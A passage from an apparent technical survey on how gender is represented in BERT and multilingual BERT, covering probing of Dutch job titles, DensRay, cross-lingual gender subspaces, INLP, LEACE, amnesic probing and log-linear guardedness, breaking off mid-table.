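These studies measure how words influence each other's predictions. Klein and colleagues asked more directly whether the vector for "plumber" itself changes when the sentence says the plumber is a woman. They trained a BERT-base-sized model on 508 Dutch books, about 26 million words, and saved copies of it at intervals over 100 passes through the training data (epochs). The original BERT learned from more than a hundred times as much text.

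For each saved copy, the researchers trained a linear SVM to separate female words from male words, such as "moeder" (mother) and "vader" (father). They describe a list of 60 word pairs, although their table of sampled words has 31. They took up to 200 occurrences of each word from the books and represented each occurrence by its last-layer vector, averaged over the word's tokens if it had been split. The test words never appeared in the classifier's training data. They left out "zij", which means both "she" and "they", and "haar", which means both "her" and "hair".

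The classifier's accuracy started at chance, passed 68% by the end of the second epoch and levelled off just above 92% after about epoch 20. By then, the model encoded the gender of such words linearly.

The main test used 5,148 sentences of the form "[subject] is een [job]", with subjects like "hij" (he), "zij" (she) or "de tante" (the aunt). Klein and colleagues projected the vector of the job title onto the classifier's weight vector. A positive score counted as male and a negative score as female, and the result was correct if it matched the subject's gender. They called a job typically female if women hold more than half of the positions in Dutch labour statistics. This division is crude, since artists count as typically male even though 41% of them are women.

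Many Dutch job titles have two forms. "Verpleegster" can only be a female nurse, while the unmarked "verpleger" was historically masculine but now serves for anyone. Men were never paired with feminine titles, which would be ungrammatical. The accuracies were:

| Subject and job title | Job typical of the subject's gender | Job untypical of the subject's gender |
|---|---|---|
| All sentences | 82.5% | 43.7% |
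| Male subject, unmarked title | 93% | 40% |
| Female subject, unmarked title | 60% | 9% |
| Female subject, feminine title | 97% | 83% |

On average, changing the subject from a man to a woman had almost no effect on whether an unmarked title had a male or female score. Typically male jobs had a male score in 93% of the sentences with a male subject and 91% of those with a female subject. Typically female jobs had a male score in 40% of the sentences, whether the subject was male or female.

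Klein and colleagues conclude that unmarked titles default to male and that context often fails to override what the model has learned about a job. The figures support the second conclusion better than the first. Even with a male subject and an unmarked title, 60% of typically female jobs had a female score, so both the job's stereotype and the masculine form affected the score.

The feminine ending had a much larger effect than the subject. But the ending is part of the word being measured, so "verpleegster" could score high without any information from the rest of the sentence. Klein and colleagues also warn that their direction may mix word endings with stereotypes. To separate the two, they suggest testing invented job titles, such as "blorateur" and "bloratrice", which have a gendered ending but no stereotype.

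### What a single direction may miss

Klein and colleagues used one direction for each saved copy of the model, whereas INLP uses a sequence of directions. Their scores therefore could not reflect any gender information along other directions. They had evidence that such information exists, because a classifier using only the most informative of the 768 numbers predicted gender with 77% accuracy, and a classifier without that number still reached more than 92%.

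They adapted the method from *The Birth of Bias* (van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues, 2022), which followed how gender developed in an LSTM, an older type of language model that reads a text one word at a time. The LSTM learned from about 90 million words of English Wikipedia. *The Birth of Bias* analysed its input embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent words before the model takes any context into account. Any gender found in the embedding for "nurse" must be a learned association, because no pronoun in the sentence can have influenced it.

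In the LSTM, a single number came to hold most of the gender information. After about four epochs, it distinguished female from male words with around 90% accuracy, compared with 93% for the whole vector. It mainly picked out female words, while information about male words was spread over the other numbers.

Klein and colleagues report a similar asymmetry in Dutch BERT. When they trained a classifier on one number at a time, it recognised male words well for many of the numbers but female words for only a few. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because their sample had more male occurrences (5,170) than female ones (4,798). A classifier with almost no information about gender may label every word male because that is the more common gender, and it would then get every male word right.

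Van der Wal and colleagues then removed gender with one to ten rounds of INLP, mainly to learn how the model represents gender rather than to obtain an unbiased model. After each round, they measured whether the LSTM's representation of a sentence about, say, a janitor was more similar to that of the same sentence about a man or about a woman. Three rounds gave the best balance. They greatly reduced the bias and barely harmed the model's ability to predict text, which deteriorated from the fourth round on.

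In the input embeddings, the first round strongly reduced the female bias of words like "nurse" but increased the average male bias of words like "engineer". It took a few more rounds before both biases had clearly fallen. A score along the first direction can therefore be a misleading measure of how a model represents the two genders.

More rounds would not necessarily have changed the Dutch result, though, because each new classifier would still have learned from words like "moeder" and "vader", whose gender is the same in every sentence. INLP would have found more directions that separate such words, but nothing in the training data would have favoured a direction for gender that comes from context.

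### DensRay and the layers of BERT

In 2020, Liang, Dufter and Schütze looked for a single gender direction in each layer of English BERT. Their paper, *Monolingual and Multilingual Reduction of Gender Bias in Contextualized Representations*, uses a method called DensRay, which starts from 23 male and 23 female family words, such as "father" and "sister", in sentences from Wikipedia. It then looks for the direction along which words of different genders are far apart and words of the same gender are close together.

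With the settings they chose, this direction has a simple meaning. Along any direction, let V_f and V_m be the variances of the female and male words' scores, and let D be the difference between their averages. The average squared distance between two words is then

- V_f + V_m + D² if their genders differ,
- V_f + V_m if their genders are the same.

DensRay finds the direction that maximises the difference between these two quantities. Because Liang and colleagues used equal numbers of male and female examples and gave both kinds of pair equal weight, the variances cancel and only D² remains. The best direction therefore joins the two averages, and is the same direction that mean projection removes. D is zero along any direction perpendicular to it, which would explain why Liang and colleagues found that removing more than one dimension harmed the model without reducing bias further.

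They tested the method on 320 sentences like "___ is a professor". BERT-base gave "he" an average probability of 0.66 and "she" 0.19. After they removed one direction from every layer, the averages were 0.48 and 0.37, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Removing the direction from one layer at a time had the strongest effect in layers 7 to 10. No single attention head (one of the components through which BERT passes information between words) had a noticeable effect, so gender is not confined to one part of the network.

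DensRay learned its directions from words that state a gender, but the directions also pick up stereotypes. In "The professor asked the nurse", "professor" scored as male and "nurse" as female. This is further evidence that stated and stereotypical gender share at least one direction.

The drop in bias is harder to interpret because Liang and colleagues removed the direction at every position, including that of the hidden pronoun, where BERT predicts "he" or "she". The edit may therefore have weakened BERT's ability to choose a pronoun for any reason, including stated gender. A prompt such as "___ is a queen" would test this, and the gendered nouns in Limisiewicz and Mareček's experiments serve the same purpose.

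### Did the model miss the cue, or did the direction?

The Dutch result could mean that the model did not carry the subject's gender over to the job title, or that it did so in a way the chosen direction doesn't capture.

Suppose, for example, that the vector for "plumber" has two numbers, the first representing the gender stated in the sentence and the second representing the stereotype. The vector is (1, 2) after "he is a" and (−1, 2) after "she is a". Along the direction (0.6, 0.8), the scores are 2.2 and 1.0. Both are positive, so both plumbers are classified as male, even though changing "he" to "she" cuts the score by more than half. Along (0, 1), both scores are 2, so the pronoun has no effect on the score. Along (1, 0), the scores are 1 and −1, and both plumbers are classified correctly. A model that ignored the pronoun would give both plumbers the same vector, so only one would be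 classified correctly, as along the first two directions.

Klein and colleagues report only the sign of the score, so a shift that didn't change the sign would not appear in their results. The formula for the gender score also leaves out the SVM's threshold, so the sign can differ from the classifier's own prediction unless the threshold is close to zero.

Translation offers some support for the first explanation. In *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025) gave three English–Italian translation models pairs of sentences that differed only in "he" or "she". Most Italian job titles mark gender, as in "il bibliotecario" and "la bibliotecaria" for a librarian. The models got both sentences right in only 6.1%, 30.2% and 38.5% of pairs. Most successes involved jobs typically done by women.

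In the follow-up paper *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026), Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues ran the same test on three language models of identical size and design. Llama 2 got 13.1% of the pairs right, a version trained further on multilingual text got 12.3%, and that version got 36.7% after it was also trained to follow translation instructions. How well a model uses the cue therefore depends on its training, so results from one BERT may not hold for another.

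These translation scores probably understate what the models can do, because the scoring software counts a translation as wrong whenever it can't detect a gender. The model may also have encoded the pronoun in its vectors and still produced the more common form of the title, so a wrong translation doesn't show that the cue was missing from them.

The best evidence for the second explanation comes from *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2019). The paper studied ELMo, a predecessor of BERT that also gives a word a different vector in each sentence. Its classifier was trained on the vectors of occupation words, each labelled with the gender stated elsewhere in the sentence. For example, it had to predict "female" from the vector for "engineer" in "the engineer went back to her home". It was right for 95.1% of the men and 80.6% of the women, so ELMo's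 vectors for occupation words encoded the stated gender.

Zhao and colleagues also compared occupation words in 400 sentences before and after swapping the gendered words around them. Of the two principal components that stood out, the first seemed to separate female from male contexts, and the second seemed to separate words like "nurse" and "cashier" from words like "lawyer" and "developer". A single direction could easily capture the second component and miss the first. However, this interpretation rests on a plot of a few selected words. The classifier could also draw curved boundaries and had only a few hundred original sentences to learn from.

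English BERT can carry stated gender from one word to another too. Limisiewicz and Mareček's probe recovered a pronoun's gender almost perfectly from the vector of a hidden noun elsewhere in the sentence. But BERT has to use context to predict a hidden noun. It is given the word "plumber", so that word's vector may encode less about the context.

Context can also affect scores along a direction learned from gendered words. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* used nine word pairs to find such a direction in each of four newer models. The scores of first names along it moved towards female when the text mentioned a nurse and towards male when it mentioned a comedian. Here the occupation influenced the name, the reverse of the Dutch test, and the paper measured shifts in the score instead of changes of sign.

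The second explanation seems at least as likely as the first, because the Dutch classifier was never trained on a word whose gender depended on the sentence. To decide between them, researchers could run a fairly simple experiment in which they train a classifier on the vectors of the Dutch job titles, each labeled with the gender of its subject, and test it on new titles. If it succeeded, that would mean the model had encoded the cue but the original direction did not capture it. If linear and nonlinear classifiers both failed, the model had probably not encoded the cue in the job title's vector by the last layer.

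## Do different languages share one gender subspace?

Multilingual BERT was trained on Wikipedia in about a hundred languages, and it represents text from all of them in the same 768-dimensional space. If it encoded gender along the same directions in every language, researchers could find the gender subspace in English, where labelled text is plentiful, and remove it for every language. Gonen and colleagues tested this on English, French and Spanish biographies and concluded that the languages share only part of their gender subspaces. A classifier trained in one language predicts gender well in the others, but removing one language's gender subspace hardly affects gender prediction in another.

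### Prediction transfers but removal doesn't

The French and Spanish biographies come from the same kind of web search as Bias in Bios and aren't translations of the English ones. Gonen and colleagues left out German because they could recover too few biographies, and they dropped professions with fewer than 500. The three remaining sets differ a good deal:

| Language | Biographies | Share about men | Professions |
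|---|---|---|---|
| English | 255,682 | 53.7% | 28 |
| French | 42,773 | 71.5% | 19 |
| Spanish | 46,931 | 72.6% | 27 |

The researchers averaged the last-layer token vectors of each biography and trained a logistic regression to predict gender in one language. They then applied it, unchanged, to the other two:

| Biographies | English classifier | French classifier | Spanish classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
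| English | 99.27% | 98.10% | 97.29% |
| French | 95.97% | 97.50% | 94.61% |
| Spanish | 84.04% | 84.10% | 85.97% |

The French classifier correctly classifies 98.10% of the English biographies, barely fewer than the English classifier. Every classifier does worse on Spanish, including the Spanish one, perhaps because Spanish often omits subject pronouns and uses "su" for both "his" and "her".

Next, they ran 100 rounds of INLP in each language and removed each of the three gender subspaces from the biographies in all three languages. Logistic regression then predicted gender with these accuracies:

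| Biographies | Nothing removed | English subspace removed | French subspace removed | Spanish subspace removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.3% | 53.7% | 97.6% | 98.1% |
| French | 97.8% | 95.1% | 71.4% | 94.9% |
| Spanish | 85.7% | 82.8% | 82.6% | 72.5% |

Removing a language's own gender subspace lowers accuracy to what always guessing "man" would give, which is 53.7% for English biographies. Removing the Spanish subspace lowers English accuracy only to 98.1%, even though a classifier trained on Spanish predicts gender in English almost perfectly.

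### Why one shared direction is enough for prediction

Gonen and colleagues explain the apparent contradiction by proposing that some gender directions are common to the languages and others belong to one language. A small example shows how this would work. Suppose that each vector has three numbers. Both languages use the first for gender, only English uses the second, and only French uses the third:

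| Group | Average vector |
|---|---|
| English women | (1, 1, 0) |
| English men | (−1, −1, 0) |
| French women | (1, 0, 1) |
| French men | (−1, 0, −1) |

An English classifier with the direction (1, 1, 0) gives French women an average score of 1 and French men −1. It therefore works in French, although the gap between the scores is half as wide as in English. If we then set the first and third numbers to zero, which removes everything that encodes gender in French, English women still average (0, 1, 0) and English men (0, −1, 0), so a new English classifier can separate them.

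The paper concludes that removal transfers only if the languages share all their gender directions. The theorem by Belrose and colleagues, that linear guardedness requires equal averages, gives a more exact condition. Removing the French subspace hides English gender from linear classifiers if and only if the difference between the English women's and men's averages lies entirely inside that subspace. The French subspace therefore needs to contain only that one English direction. A close match isn't enough, because if two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.777, removing one leaves 63% of the length of the other.

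### The overlap test

To measure how much the subspaces overlap, Gonen and colleagues compared them in pairs. For English and French, the test has three steps:

1. Project the English biographies onto the English gender subspace, which discards everything else.
2. Remove the French gender subspace from the result.
3. Measure how much of the variance from step 1 remains, using principal component analysis to see which components lost it.

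For example, suppose the English subspace has two dimensions, along which the biographies have variances of 4 and 1. If the French subspace contains the first dimension but not the second, step 2 lowers the total variance from 5 to 1. The total would fall to 0 if the French subspace contained both dimensions and stay at 5 if it contained neither.

Two unrelated subspaces overlap a little by chance. Removing 100 random directions out of 768 would reduce the variance by about 13% on average. The researchers therefore repeated step 2 with a random subspace of the same size. Removing the French gender subspace reduced the variance more than removing the random one did, but much of the variance remained. They concluded that the gender subspaces partially overlap in all three pairs of languages.

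The test counts all variance, including variance unrelated to gender. A uniformly random subspace may also be too weak a baseline, since even classifiers for an arbitrary label might overlap across languages more than random directions do.

Gonen and colleagues also calculated the cosine similarity between each of the 100 English directions and each of the 100 French ones. The highest of these 10,000 values was 0.777, between the first English and first French directions. The next highest were 0.597, between the two second directions, and 0.453, between the two third ones. The average absolute value was 0.037. Pairs of random directions in a 768-dimensional space would average about 0.029, so most of the English-French pairs are hardly more similar than random ones.

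The accuracy of the successive classifiers fits this pattern. The first two or three do about as well in another language as in their own, and after that the accuracies diverge. The paper concludes that languages share the directions that predict gender best, and that the weaker ones are specific to each language.

### Are the later directions really specific to a language?

INLP's later directions may not represent gender, because 100 rounds were more than it took to remove linearly predictable gender information in some of the languages. Once that information is gone, a new classifier can only fit chance patterns in its training data, and there is no reason to expect those patterns to match between French and English biographies. The later directions would then look language-specific whether or not the languages share a gender subspace in BERT.

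Haghighatkhah and colleagues raise this concern about studies that use INLP for interpretation, including Gonen and colleagues' study. They had used random projections to reproduce side effects of the extra INLP rounds. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found signs of the same problem in BERT. When they removed grammatical properties, INLP changed the model far more than mean projection or LEACE did.

Even directions that predict gender can differ between languages that encode it identically, because a classifier's direction also depends on the noise. In the earlier example, the averages differed by (1, 1), but the best classifier had the direction (4, 1) because the second number was noisier. If those vectors were English, and French had the same difference but with the two variances swapped, the best French classifier would have the direction (1, 4). The cosine similarity between the two directions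 would be only 0.47.

The failure to remove English gender is stronger evidence, and neither objection accounts for it. Superfluous directions can only remove more information, yet English accuracy stayed at 97.6% after 100 French directions were removed. Removing those directions hid French gender from linear classifiers, so by Belrose and colleagues' theorem they must contain nearly all of the difference between the French gender averages. If English had the same difference, removing them would have hidden English gender too. The gender differences in the two languages therefore can't be identical. It is harder to say how much they differ, because BERT encodes gender so redundantly that a small remainder may be enough for an accurate classifier.

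The unequal dataset sizes don't fully explain the result either. The French and Spanish subspaces come from far fewer biographies and could be less precise, but removing the English subspace, which comes from the largest set, also failed to hide gender in French and Spanish. And removing each subspace hid gender in new biographies in its own language.

Gender imbalance and differences in profession are more serious problems. Haghighatkhah and colleagues consider INLP more sensitive to unbalanced classes than mean projection, and more than 70% of the French and Spanish biographies are about men. The professions also differ between languages, so a gender classifier may learn different occupational cues in each. The accuracy of profession classifiers suggests that this happened. Removing a language's own gender subspace lowered it from 73.0% to 68.2% in French and from 57.8% to 51.8% in Spanish,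 while removing another language's subspace never lowered it by more than 0.7 percentage points. Some of the gender information that appears language-specific may therefore be specific to these collections of biographies.

Researchers could test this within English by drawing two separate samples of English biographies, matching one to the French set in size, gender balance and professions, and running INLP on both. If the later directions of the two English samples were as dissimilar as those of English and French, language would not be the reason for the dissimilarity.

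### Other attempts to remove gender across languages

Shao, Ziser and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure*, compared INLP with a method called SAL, which removes the direction that covaries most with the label. For binary gender and centred vectors, this is the difference between the two averages, as in mean projection. They used biographies in English, German and French, and measured the TPR gap of a profession classifier, in percentage points. These are the gaps for multilingual BERT:

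| Removed | English | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.4 | 27.6 | 22.8 |
| English direction (SAL) | 13.5 | 23.1 | 22.0 |
| German direction (SAL) | 15.8 | 27.3 | 22.1 |
| French direction (SAL) | 15.7 | 27.6 | 19.4 |
| One joint direction | 14.2 | 23.0 | 21.3 |
| English subspace (INLP) | 15.2 | 25.4 | 22.3 |

The English and French results fit partial sharing, since each language's own direction reduces its gap most. The German results don't, because the English direction reduced the German gap far more than the German direction did. The INLP row is weak evidence about transfer because INLP barely reduced the gap even in English. Ravfogel and colleagues, training within professions, had cut the English gap by more than half.

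The joint direction, which comes from pooling all three languages, doesn't have to match the direction of any single language, so Shao and colleagues point out that some gender information can remain in each. In the earlier three-number example, the difference between the averages is (2, 2, 0) in English and (2, 0, 2) in French. Pooling the two equally gives (2, 1, 1), and removing that direction leaves (0, 1, −1) in English and (0, −1, 1) in French. These remaining differences still reveal gender within each language, but they have opposite signs, so a linear classifier trained on the mixture could miss them.

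Their own method therefore removes the joint direction and then further directions from subsets of the languages. With all three languages available, it reduced the gaps to 13.6, 25.4 and 19.6. This is about as good as removing each language's own direction for English and French, and somewhat better for German.

In *Investigating Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2023) tested multilingual BERT's predictions on pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other. They counted how often the model preferred the more stereotyped sentence, which an unbiased model would do half the time. They removed bias using text in English, French, German or Dutch and tested the result in all four languages.

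INLP reduced the average distance of bias scores from 50% by only 1.1%, while SentenceDebias, which finds its subspace with principal component analysis, reduced it by 13.2%. The INLP results also varied widely. English INLP reduced the distance from 17.7 to 14.0 percentage points in Dutch but increased it from 6.1 to 8.7 in English. These averages include racial and religious bias, and each test used three samples of just 40 sentence pairs.

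In several cases the gender bias reversed instead of shrinking, so the model preferred the less stereotyped sentences. Reusens and colleagues suspect that grammatical gender in French and German strengthens the removal of gender, but they didn't test this separately.

### Grammatical gender in the vectors

In Gonen and colleagues' results, the French and Spanish gender subspaces don't have more in common with each other than with the English one. Removing the Spanish subspace left French accuracy at 94.9%, and removing the English one left it at 95.1%. For Spanish biographies, accuracy after removing the French subspace was also within 0.2 points of accuracy after removing the English one. We would expect French and Spanish to share more if the language-specific part of the subspace encoded grammatical agreement, because both languages mark the subject's gender in many places where English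 doesn't, such as articles, adjectives and job titles.

Other studies did find more sharing between similar languages. *Same Neurons, Different Languages* (2022) identified the numbers in multilingual BERT's vectors that are most informative about properties such as the gender of nouns. Across 43 languages, these numbers partly overlapped between pairs of languages, and the overlap tended to be larger for closely related or grammatically similar languages and for those with a lot of training text. According to the summary in Xiao and Li's *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026), Schröter and Basirat (2025) found that gender information transfers better between languages with similar gender categories, and that common ancestry matters less. These studies are about the grammatical gender of words, while the biographies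 are labelled with the gender of people. This difference may explain why the biographies show no special link between French and Spanish.

In *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) isolated the effect of grammatical gender by rewriting Spanish sentences. Their software changed the gender of a noun for a person, along with every word that has to agree with it, and left the rest of the sentence the same. For example, "el programador talentoso" (the talented programmer) became "la programadora talentosa". A native speaker judged 76% of a sample of the gender changes correct.

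They then compared the noun's vectors in multilingual BERT before and after the change. The first principal component of the differences accounted for nearly 20% of their variance and separated most masculine nouns from feminine ones by itself. It pointed in almost the same direction as the average difference, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. They also took the difference between the averages of unrelated masculine and feminine sentences, as studies of biographies do. Its similarity to the controlled difference was 0.80, probably because the unrelated sentences differ in content as well as gender.

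The change affected different kinds of word differently. Its average effect on articles and other determiners had a similarity of only 0.58 to its effect on nouns. So even within Spanish, no single direction represents grammatical gender equally well for every word, and averaging the tokens of a biography mixes the different directions.

Amini and colleagues also used the rewritten sentences to test ordinary probes. A classifier that predicted the noun's gender from the CLS vector was right more than 90% of the time on the original sentences, but only around 60% when the test also included the rewritten ones. It had apparently relied on other cues in the sentence, such as topics that occur more often with men. The comparison exaggerates the drop, though, because 84% of the training nouns in the larger collection were masculine. Guessing "masculine" therefore worked well on text like the original,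 but adding the rewritten sentences makes the two genders equally common.

Nouns for objects make it easier to separate grammatical gender from human gender. Spanish "luna" (moon) is feminine and "sol" (sun) is masculine, but neither has a human gender. Xiao and Li put about 6,000 such nouns from each of Spanish and French into neutral template sentences, and used the difference between the average masculine and feminine vectors as the grammatical gender direction. They removed this direction from the vectors, then measured two gaps along a separate direction for male and female meaning. The removal should eliminate the gap between masculine and feminine object nouns but preserve the gap between pairs like "actor" and "actriz".

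In multilingual BERT, the removal eliminated 97% to 98% of the gap for objects and kept 77% to 78% of the gap for occupations. In BETO, a BERT trained only on Spanish, it eliminated 98% of the gap for objects and kept 92% of the gap for occupations. Grammatical gender and the gender of people therefore have largely separate directions, with some overlap. The paper describes its score as a projection onto the removed direction, but that projection would be zero for every word, so the figures make sense only if the score was measured along the separate direction.

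The difference between averages again worked better than a classifier's direction, removing 93% of the gap for objects across models and settings, compared with 77% for a linear SVM. Researchers could compare this grammatical direction with the INLP directions from French and Spanish biographies to find out how much of the language-specific part comes from agreement.

### Erasure in morphologically rich languages

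In a language with grammatical gender, removing gender can also damage grammar. Haghighatkhah and colleagues warn that a projection aimed at one kind of gender is likely to remove the other, because words for women are nearly always grammatically feminine and words for men masculine.

Researchers sometimes want to remove the grammatical information itself, because a Hebrew or Spanish verb has many forms, and software might handle the rare ones better if their vectors reflected only the word's meaning. In *Is Probing All You Need?*, Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty (2023) extended INLP to remove gender, number, person, tense, case and verb form from BERT models of Hebrew, Spanish and English. One version removes each property from the vectors before learning the projection for the next. The other learns every projection from the original vectors and applies them all at the end.

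The step-by-step version looked better when tested with a linear classifier. In Hebrew, the classifier's average F1 score for predicting the properties (a measure that combines precision and recall) fell from 94.5 to 61.9 with the step-by-step version and to 79.6 with the version that projects at the end. The ranking was the same in Spanish and English.

Levy and colleagues also ran a test that needs no trained classifier. In the set "walked", "hiked", "strolling" and "bumped", the odd one out is "bumped" by meaning and "strolling" by grammatical form. They recorded which word's vector was least similar to the others:

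| Language | Version | Odd by meaning | Odd by form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | Original vectors | 74.4% | 8.9% |
| Hebrew | Step by step | 49.6% | 15.2% |
| Hebrew | All at the end | 84.1% | 3.5% |
| Spanish | Original vectors | 70.9% | 14.4% |
| Spanish | Step by step | 44.8% | 17.6% |
| Spanish | All at the end | 86.6% | 4.7% |

Projecting at the end is clearly better by this test, because the vectors then group words by meaning more often than before. The step-by-step version moved both figures towards the 25% expected from random choice, so it probably damaged the vectors in general. These scores cover all six properties together, so they don't measure how well either version removed gender alone.

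The same paper found a similar disagreement for gender in English BERT. After R-LACE, a linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-leaning from female-leaning words fell from 99.95% to 48.7%. But the correlation between a word's leaning and that of its 100 nearest neighbours fell only from 0.638 to 0.601.

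## Does BERT use the information in the gender subspace?

Removing gender directions changes BERT's predictions, so BERT uses at least some of the information they carry. It is harder to say how much, because the best-known experiment on the INLP subspace tests a new classifier trained on BERT's vectors rather than BERT's own predictions. Experiments that do test BERT's predictions mostly lack the controls that researchers have developed for grammatical properties.

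### Present but unused

A probe can find gender in BERT's vectors even if the rest of the model doesn't use it. Suppose a vector has two numbers, the first for gender and the second for topic, and the next part of the model multiplies the first by 0 and the second by 3. A probe can predict gender perfectly from the first number, but deleting that number won't change any of the model's predictions.

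Zakizadeh and Pilehvar extracted gender from copies of BERT with random weights, and in some layers this was easier than with the trained model. Presumably, traces of words like "she" survive the random calculations. An untrained network can't make sensible predictions, so the gender information in its vectors isn't helping it make them.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar and colleagues test whether a model uses a property by removing it from the vectors, running the rest of the model on the altered vectors and measuring how the predictions change. They call this amnesic probing. If BERT uses a property to predict words, removing that property should lower its accuracy.

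Accuracy could also fall because the removal damaged the vectors in general, so the method has two controls. The first removes the same number of random directions. If that lowers accuracy as much, there is no evidence that the model uses the property. The second restores the property by giving each altered vector 32 extra numbers that encode the correct label, then retraining the output layer. If accuracy doesn't recover, the removal must have destroyed something else.

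Elazar and colleagues used INLP to remove six properties from BERT-base, none of which was gender. These are the results for four of them, with the word to be predicted left visible in the input:

| Property | Labels | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy before | After removing random directions | After removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad part of speech | 12 | 92.3% | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
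| Type of named entity | 19 | 93.5% | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 2 | 85.1% | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 2 | 83.1% | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

A probe could detect the start of a phrase far more accurately than the 59.3% achieved by always guessing the more common label, but removing this information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage from removal.

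However, BERT learned to predict hidden words, and the results changed slightly when the researchers hid the word. Removing information about where phrases start then lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%. A property that looks unused when the word is visible can therefore look slightly useful when the word is hidden.

The effect of removing information also depends on the layer. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of the first seven layers, without masking the word, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. The later layers had largely rebuilt the information, probably from nonlinear traces that INLP had not removed. Removing gender from a single early layer could likewise have little effect even if BERT uses it.

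### Repeating the tests with fewer directions

INLP removes so many directions that the random control can become uninformative. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated three of the tests with INLP, mean projection and LEACE. BERT's original word accuracy was 94.1%. The table gives its accuracy after each removal, followed by the result for the same number of random directions:

| Method | Grammatical relations | Detailed part of speech | Broad part of speech |
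|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% (random: 4.7%) | 14.6% (random: 4.9%) | 73.0% (random: 90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (random: 94.0%) | 65.4% (random: 93.9%) | 86.9% (random: 94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (random: 93.7%) | 71.0% (random: 94.0%) | 90.2% (random: 94.0%) |

With INLP, random removal did more harm than targeted removal in two of the three tests, so those two tests could no longer show that BERT uses the property. With mean projection and LEACE, targeted removal always did more harm.

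The two failures partly reflect an unfair control. INLP's run for grammatical relations produced 779 directions, but BERT's vectors have only 768 dimensions. Removing that many random directions would almost certainly leave nothing, because they would span the whole space. INLP's own directions overlap, so removing them removes less. For detailed part of speech, the new control removed 765 random directions and left BERT with 4.9% accuracy, whereas removing 585 in the original study left it with 56.5%.

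The newer methods also passed the second control more convincingly. When the researchers gave back the labels for grammatical relations, accuracy recovered to about 97% after mean projection or LEACE, but only to 87% after INLP.

The original study's main conclusion, that BERT uses grammatical information to predict words, still holds, but the estimated effect is much smaller with the other two methods. Removing grammatical relations lowered accuracy by 85 percentage points with INLP, 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE.

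The two methods also change the rest of each vector differently, so even the difference between 15 and 7 points doesn't show that mean projection removed more information about grammar. Holstege and colleagues proved that retraining a linear classifier can cancel such differences, but BERT's output layer stays frozen in this test. The size of the drop is therefore only a rough measure of how much BERT relies on a property.

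In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024), Canby, Davies and colleagues tested removal methods more directly, using sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door". To choose between "lock" and "locks", BERT must encode "boy" as singular. A good intervention would completely change the encoded grammatical number of "boy" (completeness) without affecting the number of "keys" (selectivity). They checked both with separate probes, trained on data in which the two nouns' numbers were unrelated.

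They found a trade-off between completeness and selectivity, and no method did well on both in every layer. INLP and R-LACE, which remove a property, were far less reliable than methods that switch it to the opposite value, such as from singular to plural. The more reliable methods also changed BERT's predictions more. This suggests that moving a vector from female to male and checking whether BERT's predictions change to match may be a better test than deleting gender.

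### The biography experiment

In the best-known experiment on the gender subspace, Ravfogel and colleagues retrained a classifier to predict the 28 professions after running 300 rounds of INLP on BERT's CLS vectors. They ran the same test on word counts and FastText vectors.

They summarised the TPR gaps for the 28 professions by their root mean square, the square root of the average squared gap. Squaring keeps gaps that favour women from cancelling gaps that favour men. For two professions with gaps of 0.1 and −0.3, the average is −0.1, but the root mean square is 0.22. They also measured how closely each profession's gap followed its share of women.

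| Input to the classifier | Profession accuracy | TPR gap | Correlation of the gap with women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 78.2% → 80.1% | 0.203 → 0.124 | 0.894 → 0.670 |
| FastText | 78.1% → 73.0% | 0.184 → 0.089 | 0.896 → 0.425 |
| BERT | 80.9% → 75.2% | 0.184 → 0.095 | 0.883 → 0.470 |

Before INLP, the more women there were in a profession, the better the BERT-based classifier was at recognising women in it relative to men. INLP nearly halved the gap between women and men and weakened this pattern, but the remaining correlation of 0.470 is still substantial.

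The main results don't include a comparison with removing 300 random directions, so part of the change may come from deleting so much of the space. However, Haghighatkhah and colleagues cut the gap by about half with only 28 targeted projections, so the number of directions is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

This is good evidence that a profession classifier will use the gender information in BERT's vectors if it can, but it is not evidence about how BERT itself works. The projection came after BERT's last layer, so BERT processed the biographies as before, and the experiment didn't involve its word predictions. The classifier learned to use gender from the biographies and their profession labels, which BERT never saw in training.

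### Leakage through a classifier with many labels

Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) argued that a linear classifier trained on guarded vectors can't take gender into account. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) showed that this is true only in some cases, and that the number of labels matters.

With two labels, the argument holds under certain conditions. Suppose half of the people are women, and a linear classifier labels 60% of the women and 40% of the men as nurses. If we guessed "woman" for everyone labelled a nurse and "man" for everyone else, we would be right 60% of the time. The nurse classifier would then also be a linear gender classifier that beats chance, which is impossible if gender is guarded. If no linear classifier can predict gender with more than 51% accuracy, the shares of women and men labelled as nurses can differ by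 at most two percentage points.

This guarantee covers the overall shares, not the TPR gap. If a larger share of the women than of the men are nurses, a classifier that labels equal shares of both as nurses must make different mistakes for the two groups.

With more than two labels, a linear classifier can leak gender even when it is guarded. In the earlier example of nurses and surgeons with equal averages for both genders, the women have the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the men have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Logistic regression can't tell women from men here, but consider a classifier with four labels and these weights:

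| Label | Weights | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | Women at (1, 1) |
| B | (−1, 1) | Men at (−1, 1) |
| C | (−1, −1) | Women at (−1, −1) |
| D | (1, −1) | Men at (1, −1) |

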